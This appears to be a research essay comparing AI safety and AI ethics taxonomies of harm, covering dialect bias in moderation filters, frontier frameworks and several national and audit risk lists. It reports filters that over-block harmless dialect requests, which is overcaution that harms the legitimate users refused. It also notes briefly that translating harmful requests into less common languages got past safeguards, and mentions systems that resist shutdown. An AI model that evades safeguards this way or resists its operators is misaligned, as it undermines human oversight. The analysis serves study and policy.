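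These results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5%, worry about it a good deal, and still write "fake news" when allowed only one answer.

The most recent survey used the same questions for both sets of harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate the 24 risks in Slattery and colleagues' taxonomy. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their ratings after seeing others' reasons. Each expert could also choose three top concerns. Experts chose weapons and cyberattacks most often (26.8%), followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6%.

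The experts also estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030. They gave dangerous capabilities 21.5% if nobody took further precautions and 12% with practical, affordable ones. With those precautions, inequality and unemployment were almost as high, at 11%. But Saeri and colleagues counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, which equates one death with $100,000. Widespread job losses could pass the financial threshold without killing anyone, so similar percentages can refer to very different events.

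The experts held developers of general-purpose models highly or primarily responsible for nearly all of the 24 risks, many more than a typical frontier framework lists.

The public's worries are similarly mixed. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest in a US survey on 16 concerns. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports growing worry about jobs.

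### Filters that misread African American English

A list can also do harm through the safeguards people build from it. An early example is the toxicity classifier, a model that scores how offensive a text is so that a company can remove the text or keep it out of training data.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews early findings of bias in automated moderation. In 2019, Sap and colleagues showed that widely used datasets associated African American English with offensiveness, and that models trained on them were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive as other tweets. Davidson and colleagues found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets. Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the data. A 2022 study found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African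 American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. Dias Oliva and colleagues (2021) found that one popular service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

Unlike classifiers, which judge text that people have written, alignment training changes what a model writes. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Meta's original Llama 3 70B language model with its aligned version. They first asked directly whether the models agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or negative traits. The original model gave biased answers in 49.6% of cases and the aligned model in 8.1%. They then tested the models indirectly by having them pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", where random pairing would score 50%. The original model linked "black" to the negative word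 64.1% of the time, and the aligned model 91.4% of the time.

Sun and colleagues explain this as a kind of race blindness. They examined the internal activity that the two words produced in smaller Llama models and found that the aligned version treated them more as colours than as races, so it was less likely to activate what it had learned about avoiding racism. When they inserted activity from an explicit mention of race, the share of biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

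The explanation also casts doubt on the measure. If the model reads "black" as a colour, it may pair the word with "revolver" because revolvers are often black, rather than because it associates Black people with weapons. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned model's score was 38.5%, below chance. The experiment shows that alignment training can make a model look fair on direct questions while its indirect associations get worse, but it doesn't show that speakers of African American English get worse service.

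*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested how dialect affects text filters for image requests. The researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite each of 4,616 requests, about half of them harmful, in five varieties of English, then ran the rewritten requests through three filters: NSFW-T, LatentGuard and OpenAI's moderation service. The first two treated requests in African American English as more suspect, while OpenAI's treated them as slightly less so.

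| Filter | What it did | Standard American English | African American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | Blocked harmless requests | 15.6% | 32.4% |
| NSFW-T | Caught harmful requests | 71.6% | 88.1% |
| LatentGuard | Blocked harmless requests | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| LatentGuard | Caught harmful requests | 37.3% | 52.4% |
| OpenAI moderation | Caught harmful requests | 30.0% | 26.9% |

Chicano English fared worst on the NSFW-T filter, which blocked 43.8% of harmless requests in that dialect but only about 8% of those in Jamaican English. The filter therefore does not penalise every dialect.

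Unfamiliar spelling alone does not explain the results. Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard requests until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, and the filters still reacted differently to dialect. Retraining the NSFW-T type of filter on equal amounts of all six varieties removed the gap, which suggests that unbalanced training data caused it.

A model wrote the dialect requests, though, and real speakers may write differently. Translating the requests back into standard English confirmed that they had kept their meaning, but not that they sounded natural. NSFW-T is also a small filter from 2022, so its error rates are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026.

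Some newer studies find weaker protection for these groups rather than stricter blocking. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that safeguards often react to surface signals such as standard phrasing, so dialect speakers can receive less filtered and sometimes more toxic answers. *AfriGuard* (2026) finds that filters for unsafe text work better in English than in African languages.

### A filter that is 98% accurate

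Frontier developers now use similar safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks. Neither Sun et al. nor Kim et al. tested refusals on those subjects, so their results can't show whether such safeguards block some legitimate scientists more than others. Testers could find out by asking a model the same harmless laboratory question in several varieties of English, or by changing only the user's stated employer, and comparing refusal rates.

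A single error rate would hide the problem. Suppose a biology filter receives 10,000 harmless questions, 500 of them from scientists who write in a less common variety of English.

| Group | Harmless questions | Wrongly blocked | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 9,500 | 95 | 1% |
| Less common variety | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 195 | 1.95% |

The developer can truthfully report that the filter handles 98% of harmless questions correctly, even though it blocks one in five harmless questions from scientists in the smaller group. Halving the errors on questions in standard English would lower the overall error rate to about 1.5% without helping the smaller group.

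Neither kind of list gives a clear reason to calculate the middle row. A frontier framework such as OpenAI's covers the risk that malicious users will get dangerous help, so its testers look for harmful requests that get through. It has no heading for people the filter wrongly blocks.

The ethics taxonomies by Shelby and colleagues and by Solaiman and colleagues come closer because they include unequal performance, but they contain little or nothing about help with making a pathogen. A tester who follows them will probably check the chatbot or a speech recogniser, and may never learn that there is a biology filter to check.

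Safety teams have their own reason to break down the results by language, because an attacker needs to find only one language or variety that gets past the safeguards. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which translating harmful requests into less widely used languages got them past a model's safeguards. A filter that catches nearly every dangerous question in standard English may also miss the same question in another variety.

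## Arguments for keeping the lists apart, and replies

Safety researchers argue for concentrating on certain harms because they would be so large and permanent. Ethics researchers argue for concentrating on harms that AI systems have already caused, and ask who gets to define a catastrophe. Several of these arguments are good reasons to work on some harms first or to handle them under different rules, but they are much weaker reasons to leave a harm off a list.

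### Extinction would end every other concern

The simplest argument for putting extinction first is that AI has a real chance of wiping out humanity, and then nobody would be left to enjoy privacy, equal treatment or fair pay. Max Tegmark and Geoffrey Hinton have both argued along these lines. Kasirzadeh (2024) reports in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that Hinton, speaking on CNN, distinguished his own worries from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

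The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this thought into a rule he called Maxipok, which is that anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any future without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) rejects Maxipok even for people who believe that the long-term future matters most. It splits the value of any action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. P₀ and K₀ are the values without the action, and P₁ and K₁ the values with it:

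change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

Maxipok works only if the gain from making a surviving future better is always small compared with the gain from making catastrophe less likely. That would be true if nearly every possible future were either almost worthless or almost perfect.

Forethought gives an invented case in which the second part is larger. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would cut that chance to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable. If the future without this government is worth 100 units, the government adds 1 unit by preventing extinction and removes 5 by making life worse, but someone following Maxipok would still choose it.

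This reply is stronger for some rights harms than for others. Mass surveillance and concentrated power could last for centuries, so they matter a lot even to someone who cares mainly about the far future. A biased hiring tool or low pay for data workers probably won't shape the next thousand years. Forethought also still considers reducing existential risk important.

A simpler reply to all of these arguments is that people can put one harm first without leaving the others out. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. A developer who did this might still spend far more on preventing bioweapons than on reducing bias. But it would have to list both to compare them, and working on the largest problem is not always the best use of the next week. If fifty people already work on pathogens,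 one person testing for bias with matching CVs may do more good than a fifty-first person working on pathogens.

### Harms that nobody can undo

One argument for keeping the lists apart is that irreversible harms need action before the first case, while other harms can wait for complaints, lawsuits and corrections. People can repair a biased algorithm after seeing the harm it causes, but nobody would survive extinction to learn from it. OpenAI's criterion that a harm be immediate or irremediable follows the same reasoning.

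The claim about extinction is right. The claim about other harms holds only if somebody corrects them, and *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes cases where correction came late or not at all. An algorithm called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud in Michigan. Brian Russell, one of the people accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. A tenant-screening tool gave Davone Jackson a false arrest record, which pushed him out of low-income housing. He and his nine-year-old daughter lived in a motel room for nearly a year. New York's transport authority went ahead with a face recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%.

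Russell and Jackson at least found out that something had gone wrong. A woman ranked too low by a hiring tool usually receives an ordinary rejection. Unless someone compares the tool's rankings across many applicants, she has no reason to complain, and a policy of fixing bias after the fact never takes effect.

These cases still differ from extinction, because after MIDAS the state still existed and could clear Russell's name. That justifies different duties. A developer needs safeguards against a pathogen before release, while a hiring tool should be tested before release and also come with monitoring, a way to appeal and compensation. Each kind of duty should be on at least one list.

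Acting in advance is also harder than the argument suggests. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, examines the precautionary principle, which roughly tells decision-makers to avoid policies with a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm. The principle does not specify whether it applies to each decision separately or to many combined. Suppose each new AI model adds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and regulators stop any model that adds more than 1%. They would approve every model, but after a hundred models the total chance would be about 9.5%. A frontier framework that assesses models one at a time could have the same weakness, even for the risks it was written to prevent.

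### Short lists and enforceable thresholds

A capability threshold can hold back a release only if testers can tell when a model has reached it. Roytburg and Miller describe a related worry among engineers, which they call the Scoping Argument, that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be too general for anyone to know what to change in a model. A defender of short lists can add that if a framework contains entries nobody can measure, the company can claim to have met them, and its staff may start to treat the measurable entries as equally flexible.

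This concern is reasonable for vague entries, but not all rights harms are vague. Gender bias in rankings is at least as easy to measure as how much a model helps a novice biologist, and NVIDIA's framework already requires a review for discrimination.

Requiring a harm to be easy to measure before listing it would also remove loss of control from the safety side. That risk is among the hardest to turn into a threshold, so it should go before gender bias does. Short lists have not produced firm limits so far either. The companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored poorly on stating how much risk they would accept.

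The enforceability argument is stronger for job losses and data work, for which a capability threshold is the wrong tool. A developer could instead promise to publish what its contractors pay data workers, or to share data on how employers use its products. Enforceability is a reason to keep the list of thresholds short, but a company can also have duties that don't depend on thresholds.

### Does AI work well enough to escape control?

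Raji and colleagues object from the ethics side, mainly on factual grounds. They argue that many AI products do not work, and that critics often accept the companies' marketing claims that they do. In 2022 they called the fear of losing control "extremely premature" because it depends on the assumption that the industry can get AI to carry out any clearly stated objective, so that the main difficulty is choosing the right one.

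Their evidence came from the repository behind the AIAAIC taxonomy. From more than 800 cases they selected 283, dated between 2012 and 2021, in which a failure of the technology had led to the reported harm. They sorted the failures into four groups:

- impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face;
- engineering failures, such as missing safety features;
- failures after deployment, such as unexpected interactions with users or surroundings;
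- communication failures, when a company misrepresents what its product can do.

The sample is good evidence that AI can fail in many ways, but it is not good evidence of how often AI works, because the researchers selected cases of failure. The sample also ends before the release of ChatGPT.

As of late 2026, the premise no longer holds for the most capable models, some of which hack so well that their developers have restricted them or slowed their training. It may still hold for many ordinary products, since a model's ability to break into computer networks does not make a tenant-screening company check its records.

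The inference was also doubtful in 2022. To be hard to control, an AI system needs to be competent at something and to do the wrong thing. It doesn't need to follow instructions well, and a system that ignores its stated objective already meets the second condition. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests involved a problem of this kind, although such tests don't show that a model could successfully resist people determined to shut it down.

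Raji and colleagues make the same objection to part of AI ethics. They write that auditors of hiring tools concentrate on the four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The auditors rarely ask whether the tool can identify good employees. A tool that picked applicants at random would usually pass such an audit.

### How much evidence a harm needs

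Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that researchers have rigorously studied present harms, so these deserve attention before speculative ones. It also says extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, because the scenario depends on doubtful assumptions about how life, intelligence and technology develop, and because even a superintelligent system would meet physical limits.

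The standard in Noema covers more than past harm, because it includes suffering that is possible with "soon-to-exist technologies". Testers can therefore use evidence of what a model can do, so help with a pathogen can qualify. Loss of control remains more contested because the evidence for it is less direct.

Part of the disagreement is about whether it is worse to exclude some real dangers with a demanding standard or to admit some imaginary ones with a lenient standard. Regulators have faced the same choice. Kasirzadeh contrasts the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies favoured from the 1960s to the 1980s with an approach from environmental law that can allow protective measures before scientists are certain. Cost-benefit analysis often deals poorly with harms that are hard to quantify.

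How much evidence an entry needs depends on what it requires people to do. Fairly weak evidence can justify a heading or a test that takes a few days, but halting a useful product requires much stronger evidence. A developer can therefore list loss of control now and add heavier duties as the evidence grows, and a regulator can do the same with a social harm that researchers have only begun to measure.

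Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* similarly argues for keeping unlikely catastrophes in view while giving prominence to risks that people can already measure and reduce. It warns that a narrow focus on extinction may convince the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations, and may put off practical lawmakers to whom it sounds like science fiction. This argument concerns how much emphasis each set of harms should get, and it keeps both on the list.

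### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticise the origins of AI safety. They group seven overlapping movements under the acronym TESCREAL, from transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance people, to longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* says their paper explains how artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person across most tasks, became a dominant goal. According to Silva and Oduro, the paper links these movements to eugenics through the movements' ideas about IQ, and says they pair a promise of utopia with a threat of apocalypse.

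Silva and Oduro use this history in an argument about definitions:

1. Many people in these movements want to maximise total well-being, including that of future generations.
2. By that calculation, harm to one group looks small beside extinction.
3. People who accept the calculation have shaped what AI safety and frontier frameworks treat as catastrophic.
4. The definition therefore reflects their values, and other people could reasonably choose another.

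Silva and Oduro consider racism against Black people catastrophic because it served to justify slavery and colonialism and still shapes who benefits from modern technology.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies four routes by which AI safety ideas spread: forecasting, research papers, prize competitions, and online communities that include career advice. In describing a talk on related research, Princeton CITP says that understanding the AI safety community's epistemic culture is crucial to evaluating its claims.

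But where an idea came from does not settle whether it is true. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the danger is the same whatever the model's testers believe about the far future. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all. The origins of AI ethics are contested too. Silva and Oduro cite criticism of its roots in Western philosophy, but that criticism does not show that discrimination is imaginary.

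A list's origins do matter for two narrower questions: how much weight to give expert agreement, and when a harm counts as catastrophic. Agreement among experts who share funders, methods and forums is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent experts. No experiment can settle the second question, so the answer depends on the judgement of the people who set the threshold. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for example, is based on how much harm occurs and not on who suffers it, and a different group might have considered both.

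Cremer and Kemp accept much of this criticism without dismissing the risk. They object that researchers usually define existential risk as the loss of a vast amount of value, based on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. They would separate the study of extinction and global catastrophe from those assumptions. A person could then list extinction as a risk because it would kill everyone now alive, without any opinion on how many happy people might live in the far future.

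### A catastrophe built from smaller harms

Kasirzadeh tries to connect the two sets of harms through their causes. Under the usual view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, an existential catastrophe would be one abrupt event. In the standard example, a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips kills people so that they cannot switch it off and turns the world's resources into paperclips. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller AI harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

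Her example, set in 2040, is "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. It unfolds in five steps:

1. **Separate harms build up.** Propaganda tailored to each person ruins public debate. Criminals break into household devices, and laboratories with little expertise use AI to create pathogens. Democracies and dictatorships alike watch their citizens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.
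2. **The harms reinforce one another.** For example, people resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it, which weakens democratic institutions.
3. **A shock arrives.** An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents.
4. **The failure spreads.** Markets crash and riots begin. People no longer trust the news or one another, so governments struggle to restore order, while errors in AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications.
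5. **Recovery becomes impossible.** Countries absorbed in their own crises can't coordinate a response, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may collapse for good.

Vredenburgh compares this kind of risk to a financial crisis. Over decades, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual shortages raised no concern until the whole system had become fragile. Since the last global crisis, central banks have used stress tests to find such weaknesses early, and Vredenburgh argues that society needs similar tests for AI.

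Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects demonstrated. The pandemic showed that a crisis can spread quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the world could not recover from one. The second objection is that nobody can predict the outcome of so many interacting causes. She replies that this complexity is a reason to monitor them, and acknowledges that researchers still need to develop simulations and warning thresholds. Her scenario describes how collapse could happen but doesn't yet establish how likely it is.

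The hypothesis joins the two lists only partly, because its story does not include all six test harms. The pathogen, state surveillance and mass job losses have a clear part in it. The hiring tool has a small part at most, since Kasirzadeh mentions discriminatory profiling but not recruitment. Data workers do not appear. The story also does not depend on a system that its operators cannot stop, although the decisive hypothesis covers that harm.

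Kasirzadeh concedes in a footnote that not all social risks have existential implications, and says she chose harms that could affect whole systems. So the hypothesis connects the lists where it describes causes. A safety team that accepts it has reason to study disinformation or unemployment, and a regulator has reason to look for harms that make each other worse.

The accumulative hypothesis counts rights harms because they bring collapse closer, so it does not unite the lists on what makes a harm worth preventing. A government might track a minority so efficiently that the country becomes more stable. The injustice to that minority would be as great as before, or greater, but the hypothesis would give little reason to object unless the practice threatened humanity's long-term prospects. Anyone who used it as the only test for what belongs on a list would rename some rights harms as existential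 risks and drop the rest.

### Near-term and long-term risks

Other writers had already challenged a cruder division between near-term and long-term risks. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that the debate should not be split into these two camps, because the concerns are connected. In 2020 Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone separated four questions that the two labels conflate: whether research concerns present or much more advanced AI, whether its effects are immediate or distant, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are.

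A harm's type and severity do not determine when it occurs. A novice could use an existing model to make a pathogen next year, which would be both near-term and extreme. Job losses might begin now and continue for decades. It is therefore misleading to call rights and labour harms "near-term" and catastrophic risks "long-term".

In 2023 Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher recommended distinguishing the evaluation of particular risks from the politics of risk. Whether a model can help make a weapon is a separate question from which researchers deserve more funding, although people often argue about both at once. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) reports that safety researchers met in November 2023 with colleagues who work on fairness and accountability to discuss how to reduce both present and future harms. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*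 finds that the groups differ over priorities and solutions but overlap significantly in wanting AI to benefit people.

One argument for keeping some of the work separate is that independent communities can follow different lines of inquiry without forcing them into one view, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out. They also warn that if one team takes fairness and another takes alignment, each can leave shared problems to the other. For example, neither team might check whether a biology filter wrongly blocks scientists who write in one variety of English more often than other scientists. Separate teams can avoid this by sharing a checklist.

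### Which disagreements are about facts

Two people might agree that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and that a biased model has cost two million women €1,000 each. They could still disagree about which problem to work on first, because that choice depends on what they value. For each argument, the next table separates disagreements about facts from disagreements about values.

| Argument | Disputed fact | Disputed value |
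|---|---|---|
| Extinction comes first | How likely AI is to cause extinction, and how much current work lowers the chance | How much possible future people count beside people harmed now |
| Irreversible harms need action in advance | How often victims of other harms get a remedy | Whether a late remedy makes up for lost years |
| Short lists are enforceable | Whether extra entries weaken the existing thresholds | How much unfairness to accept for a simpler rule |
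| AI does not work well enough | What current models can do | Almost none |
| Risks need documented harm | How well tests predict real harm | Whether a false alarm is worse than a missed danger |
| The definition reflects who chose it | Whether a shared background has distorted experts' estimates | Which harms count as catastrophic, and who should decide |
| Smaller harms can accumulate | Whether they could combine into permanent collapse | Whether they matter apart from collapse |

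Evidence has changed the dispute over what AI can do more than it has changed the other disputes, because new models keep providing more of it. More tests won't settle how to weigh a small chance of everyone's death against the certainty of injustice to some people. But a list can include both harms without settling that question.

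## Attempts at one taxonomy for both sets of harms

Since 2023, researchers, auditors and public bodies have produced at least nine taxonomies and reports that cover some harms from each set. Six have categories for both the pathogen and the biased hiring tool, so one list can include both sets. Only four have a category for an AI system that its operators cannot stop, and only one has a category for data workers. Even when a list includes both kinds of harm, the people who use it often test for only one.

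François and colleagues observe that taxonomies usually sort risks by subject, by who or what caused them, or by their consequences. This choice determines which harms are grouped together.

### Sorting by cause

Slattery and colleagues sort the risks in their repository by subject and by cause. Their causal scheme records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The case of the pathogen and the case of the state that tracks a minority are both classified as harms that a human causes intentionally after deployment. The causal scheme therefore puts a catastrophic risk and a rights harm in the same category, and that category alone doesn't distinguish them.

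The team wanted a single scheme but couldn't build one from the source documents. Some had headings for causes, such as "diffusion of responsibility", and others for particular problems, such as noisy training data, and neither kind of heading fitted inside the other. The sources presented 62% of risks as arising after deployment and only 13% before it, which helps explain why harm to data workers is easy to miss.

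Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort harms to whole societies by accountability. They borrow a method from safety engineering, fault tree analysis, in which each question has answers that cover every possibility. Their questions lead to six types:

1. **Diffusion of responsibility:** no single group is accountable for the technology.
2. **Bigger than expected:** its creators did not expect it to have a major impact.
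3. **Worse than expected:** they expected a major impact but no substantial risk.
4. **Willful indifference:** they foresaw harm and went ahead for profit or influence.
5. **Criminal weaponization:** criminals intend the harm.
6. **State weaponization:** a state intends it, for instance in war or law enforcement.

Two invented stories show how the first type connects the two sets of harms. In one, employers use a free algorithm to predict whether an applicant will be arrested within a year. People who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm, so they arrest more unemployed people, and training the algorithm on those arrests reinforces its predictions.

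In the other story, companies automate their management and then most other jobs. Automated firms in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with each other, forming a "production web" that needs no human involvement. By the time people realise that the web is using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, they depend on it too much to switch it off easily.

Critch and Russell use the first story to show how part of humanity can lose power unfairly, then ask how the same could happen to everyone. In both cases, many organisations make choices that suit them, and nobody is in charge of the result. This connects discrimination to loss of control and suggests that regulating how systems interact could address both. This explanation applies less well to a single biased hiring tool, whose maker is easy to identify.

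Every harm to society has a place in Critch and Russell's scheme, but they point out that an exhaustive taxonomy can still be useless. Sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number, for example, would also cover every case. A regulator can use their types to work out whom to hold responsible, but the types don't specify what a tester should measure.

### Sorting by subject

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *NIST AI 600-1*, a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI, in July 2024. Its 12 categories include data privacy, environmental impacts, harmful bias, information security, and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) explains that the CBRN category covers both language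 models that help people without scientific training to analyse public information about weapons and specialised tools for chemical and biological design.

None of the 12 headings in NIST's list covers a system that acts against its operators. The closest, "human-AI configuration", covers interactions between people and AI systems, such as users relying too much on a system. The list includes the other catastrophic risk but omits this one, much as the ethics taxonomies tended to do.

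Zeng and colleagues (2024) compiled the largest list, in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*. They read eight government policies from the EU, the US and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies, line by line. They extracted 314 risks and grouped them into 45 categories, then grouped those into 16 broader ones, and those into four: system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

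Zeng and colleagues produced 60 of the 314 entries by combining every kind of discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as race, gender and disability, and another 72 by combining kinds of privacy violation with kinds of sensitive data. Discrimination and privacy make up 42% of the list because the team divided them so finely, so that share doesn't measure how much attention companies or governments give them.

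Zeng and colleagues also left out frontier frameworks on purpose. They wanted rules that forbid particular uses, because these are easiest to compare with binding law. Their list covers weapons but is weaker on loss of control. The category closest to loss of control is "autonomous unsafe operation of systems", which covers AI that runs other systems without a human in the loop. Only 6 of the 13 sets of company policies discussed that risk in any detail.

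President Biden's 2023 executive order warned against AI that undermines workers' rights, worsens jobs, encourages excessive monitoring of staff or disrupts the labour force. None of the company policies that were compared with government policies covered these harms. Only one, from the image-model company Stability AI, specifically covered nudity without consent, about 18 months before the Grok images.

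### Sorting by where testers should look

In their 2023 paper, Weidinger and colleagues bring the two sets of harms together by proposing three levels of testing that apply to any risk. For misinformation, for example, testers first measure how often a model produces false statements. They then study whether users come to believe those statements, which depends partly on whether the product labels AI-made content. Finally, they look at effects on society, such as changes in trust in the news.

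The same three levels of testing would work for the pathogen and the hiring tool. At the first level, testers would check whether a model gives dangerous instructions and whether it ranks women below equally qualified men. At the second, they would check whether a novice can follow the instructions and whether employers follow the rankings. At the third, they would look at the supply of dangerous materials and the number of women who lose work.

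Weidinger and colleagues argue that advances in generative AI are breaking down the old division between ethics and safety, because the risks increasingly come from the same technology on similar timescales. Their list of harms includes both instructions for making a new biohazard and the exploitation of data workers, for example by exposing annotators to toxic recordings. Including data workers is a clear improvement on DeepMind's 2021 report, which excluded harms to annotators.

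Their definition of harms to human autonomy includes AI systems "circumventing meaningful human control", but the entries beneath it are about manipulation, overreliance, and the use of people's identity or work without consent. None of them covers a system that resists shutdown.

### Sorting by scale

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) includes only harms large enough to affect whole societies or economies. Three reviewers screened 1,781 documents and kept 86, from which the team drew 13 categories. These include control, discrimination, economy, fundamental rights and warfare. The warfare category covers AI that makes nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological weapons more effective.

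Their search terms help explain the breadth. To find work from both traditions, they searched for "existential risk" and "catastrophic harm" as well as "structural harm" and "societal harm". Shelby and colleagues had searched mainly with AI ethics terms.

Uuk and colleagues list the categories alphabetically because, they write, the relative importance of the risks may vary with context and over time. They also don't judge whether any risk is plausible. This avoids the dispute over priorities, but a regulator with a limited budget still has to rank the risks itself. Like NVIDIA's wording, the focus on scale could also leave out a biased tool that only one company uses.

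### China's two versions

China's main AI standards body, TC260, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The first version put discrimination and loss of control unusually close together. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) shows both under "ethical risks", alongside challenges to the traditional social order. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* sorts risks by where they come from, so it also lists bias in a separate part on flaws in models and algorithms. A biased tool could therefore be classified twice, once for the flaw and once for its effect.

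Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that version 2.0 of the framework added labour-market effects, the misuse of AI for CBRN weapons, and a rubric for grading risks. The framework warns that terrorists could learn about weapons through systems that retrieve documents, and recommends keeping sensitive material on such weapons out of training data. Carnegie Endowment also says that a new appendix on trustworthy AI gives prominence to loss of control. China Daily adds that a new class of "derivative" risks covers effects on society as a whole, including disruption to employment.

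Version 2.0 shows that a government can expand its coverage of both sets of harms in one revision. It is still guidance, and it reflects that government's politics. The Carnegie Endowment describes the Communist Party's focus on risks from information content as unwavering. Zeng and colleagues found that entries such as "subverting state power" come from Chinese rules and companies, and noted that enforcing some of them amounts to censorship. Adding entries to a list can therefore restrict people's rights as well as protect them.

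### What the International AI Safety Report dropped

The *International AI Safety Report* went in the opposite direction. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit asked for a shared scientific assessment, and the first full edition came out in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It sorts risks into three groups:

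- **Malicious use:** criminal use of AI-made content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions:** unreliable systems and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks:** effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

According to a footnote, the new edition is narrower than the 2025 edition, which also addressed bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, writes that the team narrowed the scope after extensive consultation.

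Bengio and colleagues give two reasons. They wanted to focus on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because a careful review of the evidence is most useful where uncertainty is high. They also wanted to complement other assessments of AI's wider effects, including the work of a new United Nations scientific panel.

The first reason explains only part of the selection. The report covers harms from AI-generated media, including sexual images made without consent, although it acknowledges that the evidence for them is now robust. It also keeps job losses. So the new scope isn't limited to catastrophes or to harms nobody has yet observed, and a section on how bias changes as models become more capable could have met the stated test.

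The second reason is sound if the UN panel covers what the report leaves out. Dividing the work could produce better chapters on bias, because specialists would write them. But the summit's declaration recognised fairness, privacy and human rights as well as frontier risks. The 2026 edition has a detailed account of biological weapons but no section on discrimination, which matters if a minister reads only that report.

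### A taxonomy for auditors

Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, published version 3.0.0 of its taxonomy in July 2026. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes 70 risks in 10 categories, such as bias and fairness, privacy, security and misuse, and agentic AI (systems that plan and act with little human involvement). It maps these categories to 18 other schemes, including the EU AI Act, *NIST AI 600-1*, AIR 2024, TC260's framework and the repository by Slattery and colleagues.

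The mappings let an auditor use one test result as evidence under several schemes. For example, a finding that a model leaks personal data counts under seven of the other schemes. Each mapping records how close the match is, so a reader can tell an equivalent entry from a loosely related one.

A map of this kind can't reveal a risk that Eticas missed, because that risk would have no row. Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore also checked their taxonomy against NIST's 12 categories. It covers seven directly and four partially, but does not cover intellectual property. They prefer stating such a gap to claiming a weak match, and many of the other lists would be better if they did the same.

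### Where the six test harms go

The next table grades all nine. "Category" means "category only", and "mention" means "mention under another heading". The grades for NIST, China and the International AI Safety Report are based on their headings and summaries, and the grades for Eticas are based on the categories it has published. A general heading for privacy counts as a mention of state tracking.

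| Taxonomy | Pathogen | System nobody can stop | Hiring tool | Data workers | Tracked minority | Lost jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
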